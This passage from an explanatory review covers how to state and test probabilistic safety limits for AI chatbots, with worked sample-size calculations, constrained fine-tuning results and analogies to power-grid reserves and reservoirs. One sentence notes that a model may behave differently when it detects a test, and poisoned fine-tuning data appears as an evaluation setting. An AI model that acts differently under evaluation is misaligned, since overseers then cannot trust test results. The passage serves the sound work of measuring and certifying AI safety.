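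Some of the seven other defences they tested did as well or better. On Qwen-3.5-9B, AsFT and SafeLoRA had slightly fewer harmful answers on SST-2. On school mathematics problems, a harder task, the same two matched the constraint's harm rate on Qwen-3.5-4B, but accuracy was only 14%. The constraint also lowered accuracy on that task, from 63% with no defence to 27%. A separate defence called Antibody, which also changes the first stage, left fewer harmful answers on SST-2 and on a news classification task.

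The 5% in this constraint refers to lost likelihood on a fixed set of safe answers, not to the share of harmful answers, which was between 34% and 78% on SST-2. The constraint is only meant to keep the new model close to the reference model, so it preserves any faults the reference model has.

The link between likelihood and harm is also weak. The first stage trained the models to make the safe answers more likely, yet it increased the share of harmful answers for two of the three models, in Llama's case from 55% to 79%. Lowering the permitted violation rate ε from 0.2 to 0.01 makes the promise much stronger, but it had little effect on Qwen-3.5-4B, which gave harmful answers 31%, 32%, 30% and 31% of the time with ε at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

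The clearest example is in an appendix, where Entesari and Fazlyab start from a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B produced by Antibody's first stage. About this model, they report that 20% of its answers were harmful. After fine-tuning on poisoned SST-2 data, the figure rose to 38% under their constraint and 27% under Antibody's second stage. They conclude that likelihood on the safety examples doesn't fully capture the added safety, and add that they hadn't readjusted their settings for the new reference model. On the mathematics task, starting from the same model, the figure rose to 35% under their constraint and 52% under Antibody.

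### Choosing among a model's outputs

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put the chance constraint on the choice of output. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, propose a step that can follow any AI model. For a chatbot, it works like this:

1. The model writes several candidate answers.
2. A second model, the safety classifier, labels each one safe or unsafe.
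3. The system estimates the probability that an answer with each label is really harmful, using test cases whose true status is known.
4. It picks the best answer whose probability of harm is within the limit. If there isn't one, it gives a default response, such as a refusal.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the classifier labels 1% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones as safe, and 10% of all candidates are harmful. The probability that an answer labelled safe is harmful is then

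0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14%

This is well within a limit of 1%. But if half of the candidates are harmful, as they might be during an attack, the same calculation gives 1.2%, which is over the limit even though the classifier is no worse. The user has to supply the share of harmful candidates, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that figure is.

Kim and colleagues use the same test cases to train the classifier and to measure its errors, which would normally make the classifier look more accurate than it is. To compensate, they count a harmful case as labelled safe if a small change in the classifier's output would have given it that label. They count a harmless case as labelled safe only if it would keep that label under any such change. If these rules changed the 1% and 80% in the example to 2% and 75%, the estimate would rise from 0.14% to about 0.3%.

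This is a true upper bound only if the test cases represent real use well and similar inputs produce similar classifier outputs. The default response must also be safe. Stopping is usually safe for a slow robot, but a refusal may not be safe for someone who asks a medicine chatbot about an overdose.

Their strongest results come from a simulation in which an agent must reach goals without entering hazardous areas. The simulator supplied ten million labelled cases, half safe and half unsafe. At the strictest settings, the agent entered a hazard three times in 10,000 episodes of 1,000 actions each. Agents trained with a limit on average cost earned similar rewards but entered hazards between 1,000 and 3,000 times, or once every three to ten episodes.

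Few real applications have ten million correct labels. Kim and colleagues proved a bound on how much data the method needs to keep both kinds of classifier error below a level α. The bound grows as α^(−2n), where n is the number of dimensions in the input. With ten dimensions, halving α multiplies the bound by about a million. The method's results improved with more data, and it may need far less in practice than the bound implies. But the bound gives little reassurance for inputs as complex as text.

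The language test was smaller and used OPT-1.3B, an older model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the measured violation rates stayed below the chosen limits. But the cost model from Safe RLHF supplied the safety labels for the test cases. A simpler system, which dropped the safety margin and trained its classifier in the standard way, did about as well when the whole classifier was trained, so the experiment provides little evidence that the more elaborate training helps with text.

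Choosing an answer in the last step can also raise the violation rate above the estimate. Suppose 0.5% of all answers labelled safe are harmful, but harmful answers tend to look more helpful. If the system always picks the most helpful-looking answer, more than 0.5% of the answers users see will be harmful. Mohandas also controls answers after the model writes them, but uses a statistical test on repeated samples, so the method belongs with testing.

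### When the constraint limits a stand-in for harm

All of these language experiments put the constraint on something easier to compute than harm, such as a cost model's score or the likelihood of a fixed answer. To get some idea of how well the improvements carry over, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from their Llama models. GPT-4 rated 46% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, while the cost model scored 77% within the limit. For their own method, HC-RLHF, the figures were 69% and 91%. GPT-4 and the cost model graded answers to mostly different prompts, which could account for part of the gap. HC-RLHF still did better than Safe RLHF on both measures, and when GPT-4 compared the two models' answers, it rated HC-RLHF's less harmful more often than Safe RLHF's.

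The results for the 2026 inference-time method are less encouraging. As λ increased from 0 to 2, the cost model's harm scores for the chosen answers fell sharply, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings were highly correlated (0.73), as if it were rating overall quality. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if the system had mainly learned to pick answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. Human ratings of the same answers could settle the question.

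Entesari and Fazlyab suggest putting the constraint on a reward model's scores for answers the AI model writes, instead of on fixed examples. This would bring the constraint closer to what users see, but any errors in the reward model would remain.

A company can account for these errors by adding a second figure. If a classifier flags some answers as harmful, then

P(harmful) ≤ P(flagged) + P(harmful but not flagged)

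Suppose the medicine chatbot's classifier flags 5% of answers before training, and pharmacists find that another 0.5% are harmful but not flagged. Training then reduces the flagged share to 0.5%. If unflagged harmful answers are still 0.5% of all answers, at most 1% of answers are harmful, and the chatbot satisfies its constraint with p = 0.99.

But training favours anything that lowers the classifier's score, including harmful advice worded in a way the classifier doesn't recognise. If this raises the missed share to 2%, as many as 2.5% of answers could be harmful while the classifier still flags only 0.5%. The pharmacists have to grade a new sample of unflagged answers from the trained model, because their earlier figure may no longer apply.

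## Testing whether the constraint holds

The number of answers the pharmacists must grade depends on two probabilities. The violation probability ε is the largest share of the chatbot's answers that may be harmful, here 1%. The test confidence 1 − δ is the probability that the test doesn't certify a chatbot that exceeds this limit. No finite sample brings δ to zero, because a chatbot that exceeds the limit can still pass by chance. For example, a chatbot with a violation rate of 2% has a 13% chance of giving 100 good answers in a row.

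A tested claim has to give both a limit and a confidence level, as in "at most 1% of answers are harmful, with 95% confidence". The 95% means that a chatbot over the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It is not the chance that this particular chatbot complies.

### Samples without a violation

Suppose the pharmacists grade n answers to randomly drawn questions and find nothing harmful. If the true violation rate were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, and at higher rates it would be lower still. The company can therefore rule out rates above ε once this chance is at most δ:

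(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right side is 298.1, so the company needs 299 clean answers.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean answers needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, n clean answers rule out violation rates above roughly 3/n, so reducing ε by a factor of ten takes ten times as many answers. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more answers. At ε = 0.01, conformal risk control needs only a third as many clean cases as the test at 95% confidence, because its guarantee has no separate confidence level.

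A test that tolerates no violations also rejects many good chatbots. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half of what the company allows, has only a 22% chance of giving 299 clean answers in a row. The company can reject fewer good chatbots by grading more answers and allowing a few violations.

| Violations allowed | Answers needed for ε = 1% at 95% confidence | Chance that a chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
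|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% |

### Samples with violations

The second table comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After x violations in n answers, the upper bound on the rate is the value u at which x or fewer violations would have probability δ:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = δ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. When x = 0, this reduces to the zero-violation rule. A two-sided interval adds a lower bound in the same way and allows δ/2 for each end, so its upper end is higher. After 299 clean answers, a two-sided 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.2%, so a company quoting an interval has to say whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

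These intervals are often wider than people expect. In *PresenceBench* (2026), human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 answers from language models, a rate of 3.6% with a 95% interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found 3 failures in 90 answers, which is nearly the same rate, but the interval is 0.7% to 9.4%. Comparing two versions of a system is even harder. The models had 6 failures in 72 answers when instructed one way and 1 in 72 when instructed another, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

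Before testing, the company has to fix the sample size and the number of violations it will allow. Suppose the true violation rate is 1% and the company reruns the 299-answer test until the chatbot passes. Each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, so within 14 attempts the company will more likely than not have its certificate. Testing 20 candidate models and releasing one that passes has the same flaw. The company can correct for this with the union bound, giving each candidate a δ of 0.05/20, which takes 597 clean answers per model instead of 299. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a bound that covers every candidate at once, so a developer may see the candidates' test results before choosing a language model to grade other models' answers. Its certificate, like the one from the pharmacists' 299 answers, lapses if there is a change in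 the supervised model's weights, instructions or method of picking words, or in the mix of prompts.

### Designing from sampled cases

So far the decision was fixed before the test. The scenario approach uses sampled cases to make the decision. The planner draws N cases from the reference distribution and picks the best decision that respects the limit in all of them. A decision fitted to its own sample will look better there than it really is, so N has to be larger than in a test. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) gives a sufficient size for convex problems, where d is the number of decision variables:

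N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

Suppose an oil supplier sets stocks at ten depots, wants at most a 5% chance that any of them runs short, and sets δ to one in a million. Then N ≥ 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 winters. The supplier stocks each depot to meet the highest demand it faced in any of those winters.

This example also shows why d matters. The plan depends only on the record winter at each depot, so at most ten of the 953 winters affect it. A new winter causes a shortage only if it sets a new record at some depot. For each depot, the chance that the latest of 954 winters holds the record is 1 in 954, so the chance of a shortage somewhere averages at most 10/954, or about 1%. That is far below the 5% the supplier allowed, which helps explain why a scenario method was so overcautious on the 118-bus grid described earlier.

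Some of that caution comes from the formula. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) gives an exact binomial condition for convex problems. The condition has the same form as the Clopper-Pearson equation with d − 1 violations, as if the supplier had tested a fixed plan and seen nine shortages. By this condition, 643 winters are enough.

The required sample still grows with d, which rules out the method for a language model's weights. With 8 billion weights and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 320 billion cases, and it wouldn't apply anyway because the problem isn't convex. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) replaces the dependence on d with a safety margin, but the sample size then grows with 1/ε². In its example, with ε = 0.03, this approach needs a smaller sample when there are at least 573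 variables.

A simpler remedy is to design the plan by any method and then test it on fresh cases. For the supplier's ε and δ, the finished plan must meet the constraint in each of 270 fresh winters, whether it has ten variables or 8 billion. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) describes a procedure that designs a plan from a smaller sample, tests it, and starts over if it fails.

### Testing a single question while the user waits

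All of these tests concern an average over cases. Mohandas tests one question at a time, by having the model answer it repeatedly:

1. Generate an answer, and let an automatic checker mark it valid or invalid.
2. Compute the share of invalid answers so far, R, and the margin r given below.
3. If R + r is at most ε, certify the question and show the user the next answer.
4. If R − r is above ε, treat the limit as refuted and decline to answer.
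5. Otherwise return to step 1. After 40 answers without a verdict, record the question as undecided and decline.

After n answers, the margin is

r = √( ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

The double logarithm lets the system check the results after every answer and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary test. Mohandas tried the method on Llama 3.3 70B with factual questions, at 95% confidence and ε = 0.4, so a certified question may still get a wrong answer two times in five.

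| Questions | Certified | Refuted | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 14.7 |
| Hard, such as questions about future events | 0% | 100% | 6.1 |

The averages for easy and hard questions don't fit the printed formula. Even if every answer is valid, the margin is 0.407 after 16 answers and doesn't fall below 0.4 until the 17th, when it is 0.395, so the method can't certify a question before then. Refuting takes at least seven answers, even if all of them are invalid. Either the experiment used a different rule or the averages are wrong. If it used a different rule, the proof of 95% confidence may not cover the certificates. The verdicts on the easy questions are still plausible, because in a test with a fixed sample size, six valid answers out of six would rule out a rate of invalid answers above 40%.

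The formula also requires many answers to certify a low limit. With a maximum of 40 answers, it can't certify any limit below 26%. At ε = 0.01, it requires about 32,000 valid answers to a single question, compared with 299 in a fixed test, because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, even when there are no failures. The proof also assumes that the answers are independent, which can fail if a system reuses earlier computations or picks words with very little randomness. Mohandas acknowledges this, and also that the automatic checker may be wrong.

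### Adding up the probabilities of answers

A developer who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. Suppose the medicine chatbot starts an answer with "Take" with probability 0.3, continues with "ten" with probability 0.01, and then writes "tablets" with probability 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.0015. If ten tablets is a dangerous dose, the question's violation rate is certain to be at least 0.15%, not just with 95% confidence.

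All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token and is far too large to search completely. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the branches most likely to turn harmful. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless answers, take the direction in which the averages differ, and start with partial answers that are both probable and close to that direction. The total probability of the harmful answers they find is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, though the bound is weaker if the direction guides the search poorly.

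In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and any answer that named one of three chemicals counted as a violation. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no violations and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 0.264 for the violation rate, about the same as for a dozen answers with no violations. At the usual level of randomness, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4, and about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for a similar request to Llama 3.2 3B. These results disprove any claim that the models never give such answers. They don't show whether Phi-4 meets a 1% limit, because its true rate could lie anywhere between the lower bound found by the search and 26%.

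To show that a question is safe, the developer also needs an upper bound on the violation rate. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds in one search. It always extends the most probable unfinished answer, grades answers as they are completed, and tracks the total probability of acceptable, violating and unfinished answers. If those totals are 70%, 12% and 18%, the violation rate is between 12% and 30%. The bounds hold whenever the search stops.

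Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt safe if its violation rate was at most 10% and risky otherwise. The table gives their results for toxic language on 300 prompts. The sampling method in the comparison also adds up exact probabilities, but only for the answers it draws.

| Model | BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Sampling: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |
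| Gemma 3 12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 52 / 0 / 248 |
| Qwen3 30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |

Across five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on this task and 1.2 times as many on insecure code. The larger figure is partly due to the choice of comparison. The budget allowed sampling about 78 full-length answers per prompt, and if 16 of those were toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval would lie entirely above 10%. Anyone who accepts 95% confidence could have resolved many of the open prompts from the same samples.

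If the prompts are a random sample, a developer can also test the two-level constraint described earlier, which limits the share of prompts whose violation rate exceeds a threshold. In a task that encouraged models to reveal email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues counted the risky prompts among 300 and applied Clopper-Pearson to the count. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their adversarial collection were risky for each of the five models. To certify safety instead, a developer would have to count the open prompts as risky too.

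The method covers only answers of 16 to 32 tokens, and the tree grows quickly with length. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't have. For Qwen3 4B on the toxicity task, an average of 22% of the probability was still unresolved at the end. Certifying a 1% limit would require the unresolved share to be below 1%.

### Graders that miss violations

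Every method above assumes that the grader's verdicts are correct. If the grader catches a share s of violations, the true violation rate is the flagged rate divided by s. If it misses half of them, a 1% bound on the flagged rate gives only a 2% bound on the true rate. To bound the true rate at 1%, the company has to show that the flagged rate is below 0.5%, which takes 598 clean answers instead of 299.

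A grader can have high overall agreement with human experts even if s is low. In *PresenceBench*, 347 of the 360 answers were fine, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with the raters on 96% of answers and caught no violations. The company should measure s on answers it knows to be harmful, preferably ones this chatbot wrote, since a grader may do well on crude examples and miss subtle ones.

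### Trials that count for less

The formulas also assume independent trials. Suppose the 300 test questions are really 30 questions, each phrased in ten ways, and the chatbot gets all ten phrasings right or all ten wrong. If it answers everything correctly, the test counts as 30 trials and rules out only failure rates above 9.5%. Real near-duplicates fall between this and full independence, so a benchmark can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent prompts would.

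Repeating the same prompt has a similar effect. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 82% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three answers, while a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. A company that wants to estimate the average failure rate from 3,000 graded answers should use 3,000 different prompts.

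Judging an individual prompt does require repeated answers, though, and three can easily miss failures. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of producing no failures in three answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that the label from a single answer differed from the majority label of 20 answers on 7.5% of prompts, and that using three answers reduced this to about 5%.

Increasing the sample size does not correct for test questions that differ from what users ask, or for a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

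### Failures too rare to test for

Suppose the company wants to show that fatal advice occurs at most once in a million answers. A language model can write the 3 million answers this requires, but at one minute each, the pharmacists would need 50,000 hours to grade them, or about 25 working years. An automatic grader could narrow the search to a few thousand flagged answers. But showing by direct sampling that the grader misses fewer than one fatal answer per million would again require people to grade 3 million answers. The company could instead measure the grader's catch rate on known fatal answers and hope that the chatbot's own mistakes resemble them.

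*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. The other is redundancy. If three programs vote, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, then two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were much more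 common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Checking that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as checking the whole system.

A company that puts a filter behind its chatbot faces the same difficulty. If the chatbot gives fatal advice once in 1,000 answers and the filter misses one fatal answer in 1,000, the company might multiply the two rates and claim that fatal advice reaches users once in a million answers. That is correct only if the filter misses one in 1,000 of this chatbot's fatal answers. If both models learned from similar text and make the same error about some drug, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

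Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, after t₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours must already have seen a billion or have strong reasons to expect them. A good record with earlier products is a weak reason. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, similar reasoning gives it an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of succeeding again.

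Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing their aircraft requirement would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, but 1.1 million years for one that receives ten inputs a second. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all.

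Two decades after the original work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. The doubt was now about whether the testing equipment worked properly and whether outputs were judged correctly. Suppose the medicine company sees a 5% chance that its grader misses some kind of fatal advice. Running ten times as many answers past the same grader would not reduce that 5%. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000, which some readers had attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and the budget.

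Littlewood and Strigini reported replies from two opposing sides. Some practitioners thought it infeasible to assign failure probabilities to design faults. They thought demanding such figures wasted resources and encouraged self-delusion, and they wanted better practices without numbers. Others used the impossibility of proof to defend existing certification, which sets a very low failure rate and then accepts evidence that can't establish it. Littlewood and Strigini answered that choosing between sets of practices still means judging which one makes accidents rarer, which is a question about probabilities. Their answer seems right, and a regulator can accept it and still conclude that nobody can yet justify much confidence in a given system.

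In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) tries to find the point at which testing AI models stops being informative. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect common failures, since a clean result (no failures) rules out failure rates above 0.57%. But it can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because the chance of a clean result is 59% at the first rate and 77% at the second. For any rate below about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts changes the odds between that rate and half that rate by less than a factor of two.

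Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per attempt than a fixed set of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence if an unsafe model violates the constraint on 1 in 1,000 prompts and a safe one on 1 in 2,000. But the company would have to know the team's success rates on safe and unsafe models, and if the team breaks both equally often, its failure provides no evidence.

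For harms too rare to measure by testing, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The medicine company could write a short conventional program that blocks every dose above a listed maximum, and check its code line by line. Littlewood and Strigini's caution about proofs applies here too, since a proof covers a formal description and not the world. The program could work as designed and still allow a fatal dose if the chatbot wrote it as "the whole bottle".

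## Preparing for the violations that the constraint permits

A constraint with p = 0.99 permits violations in up to 1% of cases and doesn't specify what happens in them. If the medicine chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day, it may give 1,000 harmful answers a day without breaking its constraint, so the company needs a plan for those answers. People who manage power grids and reservoirs have the most experience with such plans. Grid operators prepare further steps for when their reserves run out, and reservoir planners measure how long failures last and how severe they are.

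### Reserves that suffice 99% of the time

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, so grid operators pay some power plants and large customers to stand ready to raise or lower their output or consumption. EU law uses a kind of chance constraint to set how much of this reserve they need. Article 157 of *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires operators to hold enough reserves to cover shortfalls "for at least 99 % of the time", based on historical records. A separate clause requires the same for surpluses.

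In continental Europe and the Nordic countries, the records must span at least one full year and end no more than six months before the calculation. One percent of a year is about 88 hours. An operator could therefore comply while running out of reserves against shortfalls for 88 hours a year and against surpluses for another 88.

The regulation also requires reserves to cover the largest imbalance that a single failure can cause, such as the loss of the biggest power plant, whatever the probability of that failure. The 99% rule alone might not ensure this, because it allows reserves to be insufficient for 88 hours a year, and the plant might fail for only ten. If the biggest plant produces 1,000 megawatts and past shortfalls were at most 800 megawatts 99% of the time, the operator needs 1,000 megawatts of reserves. In the continental and Nordic grids, it may rely on a neighbour only for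 the part above the 99% level, here 200 megawatts, and never for more than 30% of the largest failure.

Hou and Roald give reserve sizing as their example of chance constraints in practical use. *Procurement of frequency control reserves in self-scheduling markets using stochastic programming approach* (Abbaspourtorbati and Zima, 2013) describes a method for Swissgrid, the Swiss national grid operator, that minimises the cost of buying reserves subject to a security requirement. Like the EU rule, the requirement is partly probabilistic and partly fixed. Since September 2025, according to Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030*, the operator has calculated its needs separately for each four-hour block of the following week, using past imbalances, the outage of the largest plant, and past voluntary energy offers from plants without a reserve contract.

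Sometimes nobody can meet the constraint. Most of Switzerland's flexible plants are hydroelectric, and in some seasons they may offer too little reserve to meet the security requirement at any price. *Scarcity Mitigation and Risk-Averse Clearing Model in the Swiss Reserve Market* (Abbaspourtorbati, Cherkaoui and Zima, 2016) proposes a way to decide how far to relax the requirement by weighing it against the expected cost. Swissgrid now buys part of its February-to-May reserves the year before. The EU regulation also requires operators to agree on an escalation procedure for a severe risk of insufficient reserves. A company whose chatbot can't reach 99% needs a similar procedure, including advance agreement on who may lower p and for how long.

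### What comes after the reserves

Europe's electricity reserves respond in stages. After a large plant fails, primary reserves across the continent respond automatically within 30 seconds. Secondary reserves in the affected area replace them within about five minutes, and an operator can activate tertiary reserves if the imbalance lasts longer than 15 minutes. Each stage frees the previous one to respond to the next failure.

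The primary reserves have a much stricter standard than 99%. The *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a method based on covering imbalances likely to happen once in 20 years. The difference makes sense because the acceptable ε for one safeguard depends on the quality of the next. A country that runs out of slower reserves can still use the shared primary reserves and help from neighbours, but if the primary reserves run out, very little is left before the grid starts to disconnect customers.

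Operators also act before they run out of reserves. Under the EU regulation, a grid enters an "alert state" if its reserve capacity falls by more than 20% for longer than 30 minutes and the operator cannot make up the loss. Swissgrid has contracts with neighbouring operators for emergency assistance. Operators can also ask or pay large customers to use less electricity.

The last measure is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest. If the grid's frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out everyone. Automatic switches in continental Europe therefore start cutting off customers when the frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to 49, and by 48 hertz they can remove close to half of all demand.

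### One day in ten years

Load shedding is so disruptive that planners also limit how often they expect to need it. The traditional criterion in North America is "one day in ten years". Planners simulate thousands of years of weather, demand and plant failures, count the days with any supply shortfall, and add capacity until the average, called the loss-of-load expectation, is at most 0.1 days a year. This limit allows violations on about one day in 3,650.

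Some people have read the same words as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year, which is usually much less strict. If a typical shortage lasts three hours, that reading would allow eight shortages in a decade instead of one.

The daily count ignores how much demand goes unmet and for how long. The two grids below both meet the criterion.

| Over ten years | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a shortage | 1 | 1 |
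| Length of the shortage | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Average demand cut off | 500 MW | 10,000 MW |
| Energy not delivered | 500 MWh | 200,000 MWh |

The last row gives expected unserved energy, the average amount of demand that goes unmet in a year, which is 50 megawatt-hours for A and 20,000 for B. Many planners now prefer this measure to the count or report both. Australia's national electricity market has long limited it to 0.002% of demand. The US Department of Energy used the same percentage in a 2025 reliability study, together with a limit of 2.4 hours a year.

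Unserved energy is still an average, so a limit on it can permit a rare disaster. Suppose a grid delivers 400 million megawatt-hours a year and fails once in 200 years, for three days that leave a million megawatt-hours unserved. That averages 5,000 megawatt-hours a year, within the 8,000 that the Australian percentage allows. The loss-of-load expectation is 0.015 days a year, also well within its limit. A planner who wants to exclude such a disaster has to limit the size of single events, or use a tail measure such as CVaR with a very small ε.

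### Texas and Iberia

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze power plants and cut their gas supply while demand for heating soared. A joint investigation by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, found that the Texas grid operator ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts over nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. State officials later attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Counted by days, this shortage was equal to three mild evenings on which a few neighbourhoods lost power for an hour.

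Load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers, probably saved the Texas grid. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes many more generators would have disconnected. Utilities normally rotate the cuts so that each area loses power only for a short time, but these cuts were so deep that many utilities couldn't rotate them without cutting off hospitals and other critical users. Some of the cuts also worsened the power shortage by hitting gas facilities that supplied the power plants, because nobody had listed those facilities as critical.

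Texas regulators responded in 2024 with a three-part standard. It keeps the limit of one event in ten years, and adds that an event should last less than 12 hours and should not exceed the outages that utilities can safely rotate among customers. Each of the two added limits may be exceeded with a small probability, which makes them chance constraints on severity.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 for a different reason. ENTSO-E's expert panel traced the blackout to excessive voltage. As voltage rose, protection systems disconnected generators, which pushed voltage higher and triggered more disconnections. It happened around midday in spring, with plenty of generation available. Loss-of-load expectation and expected unserved energy, as planners usually calculate them, would not have revealed the risk, because they measure only whether there is enough capacity to meet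 demand.

Automatic load shedding began but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers helps when supply is short, but it can make excessive voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. A chatbot's refusal can likewise make the situation worse, as with the user who asks about an overdose.

### Reliability, resilience and vulnerability

Reservoir planners have standard measures for what the daily count leaves out. Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982), in *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria for Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*, classed the state of a system in each period as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and defined three quantities:

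- Reliability is the probability that a period is satisfactory. A chance constraint limits this one.
- Resilience is the probability that a satisfactory period follows an unsatisfactory one. If it is 0.5, failures last two periods on average.
- Vulnerability is the expected severity of a failure. To estimate it, the planner takes the worst shortfall in each unbroken run of bad periods and averages these.

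Suppose two reservoirs should each deliver 100 units of water a year. Their shortfalls over ten years are as follows.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reservoir B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both delivered in full in eight years out of ten, so either both would satisfy a given chance constraint on annual delivery or both would fail it. Their other two measures differ a lot.

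| | Reliability | Resilience | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir A | 8/10 = 80% | 2/2 = 100% | (10 + 20)/2 = 15 |
| Reservoir B | 8/10 = 80% | 1/2 = 50% | 60 |

A recovered the year after each shortage. B had two bad years and recovered only after the second. In the worse year, its customers lost more than half their water. Farmers with orchards could probably survive A's shortages but not B's.

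The three measures are linked. In the long run, the number of new failures per period is

(1 − reliability) × resilience

A fails 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 times a year, or twice in ten years, and B fails 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. At a fixed reliability, a system that recovers faster fails more often, so someone who counted only separate incidents would rank B above A.

Operators can also improve one measure by letting others worsen. If B's operator had seen the drought coming and had room to store the water, it could have held back 25 units in each of years 3 and 4 and used them in years 5 and 6, leaving each of the four years 25 units short. Vulnerability would fall from 60 to 25, but reliability would fall from 80% to 60% and resilience from 50% to 25%. Many customers would prefer this, though it would violate a constraint with p = 0.8. Reservoir release rules can include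 such early rationing if the planner has decided that a deep shortage is worse than several mild ones.

### Refusal and human takeover

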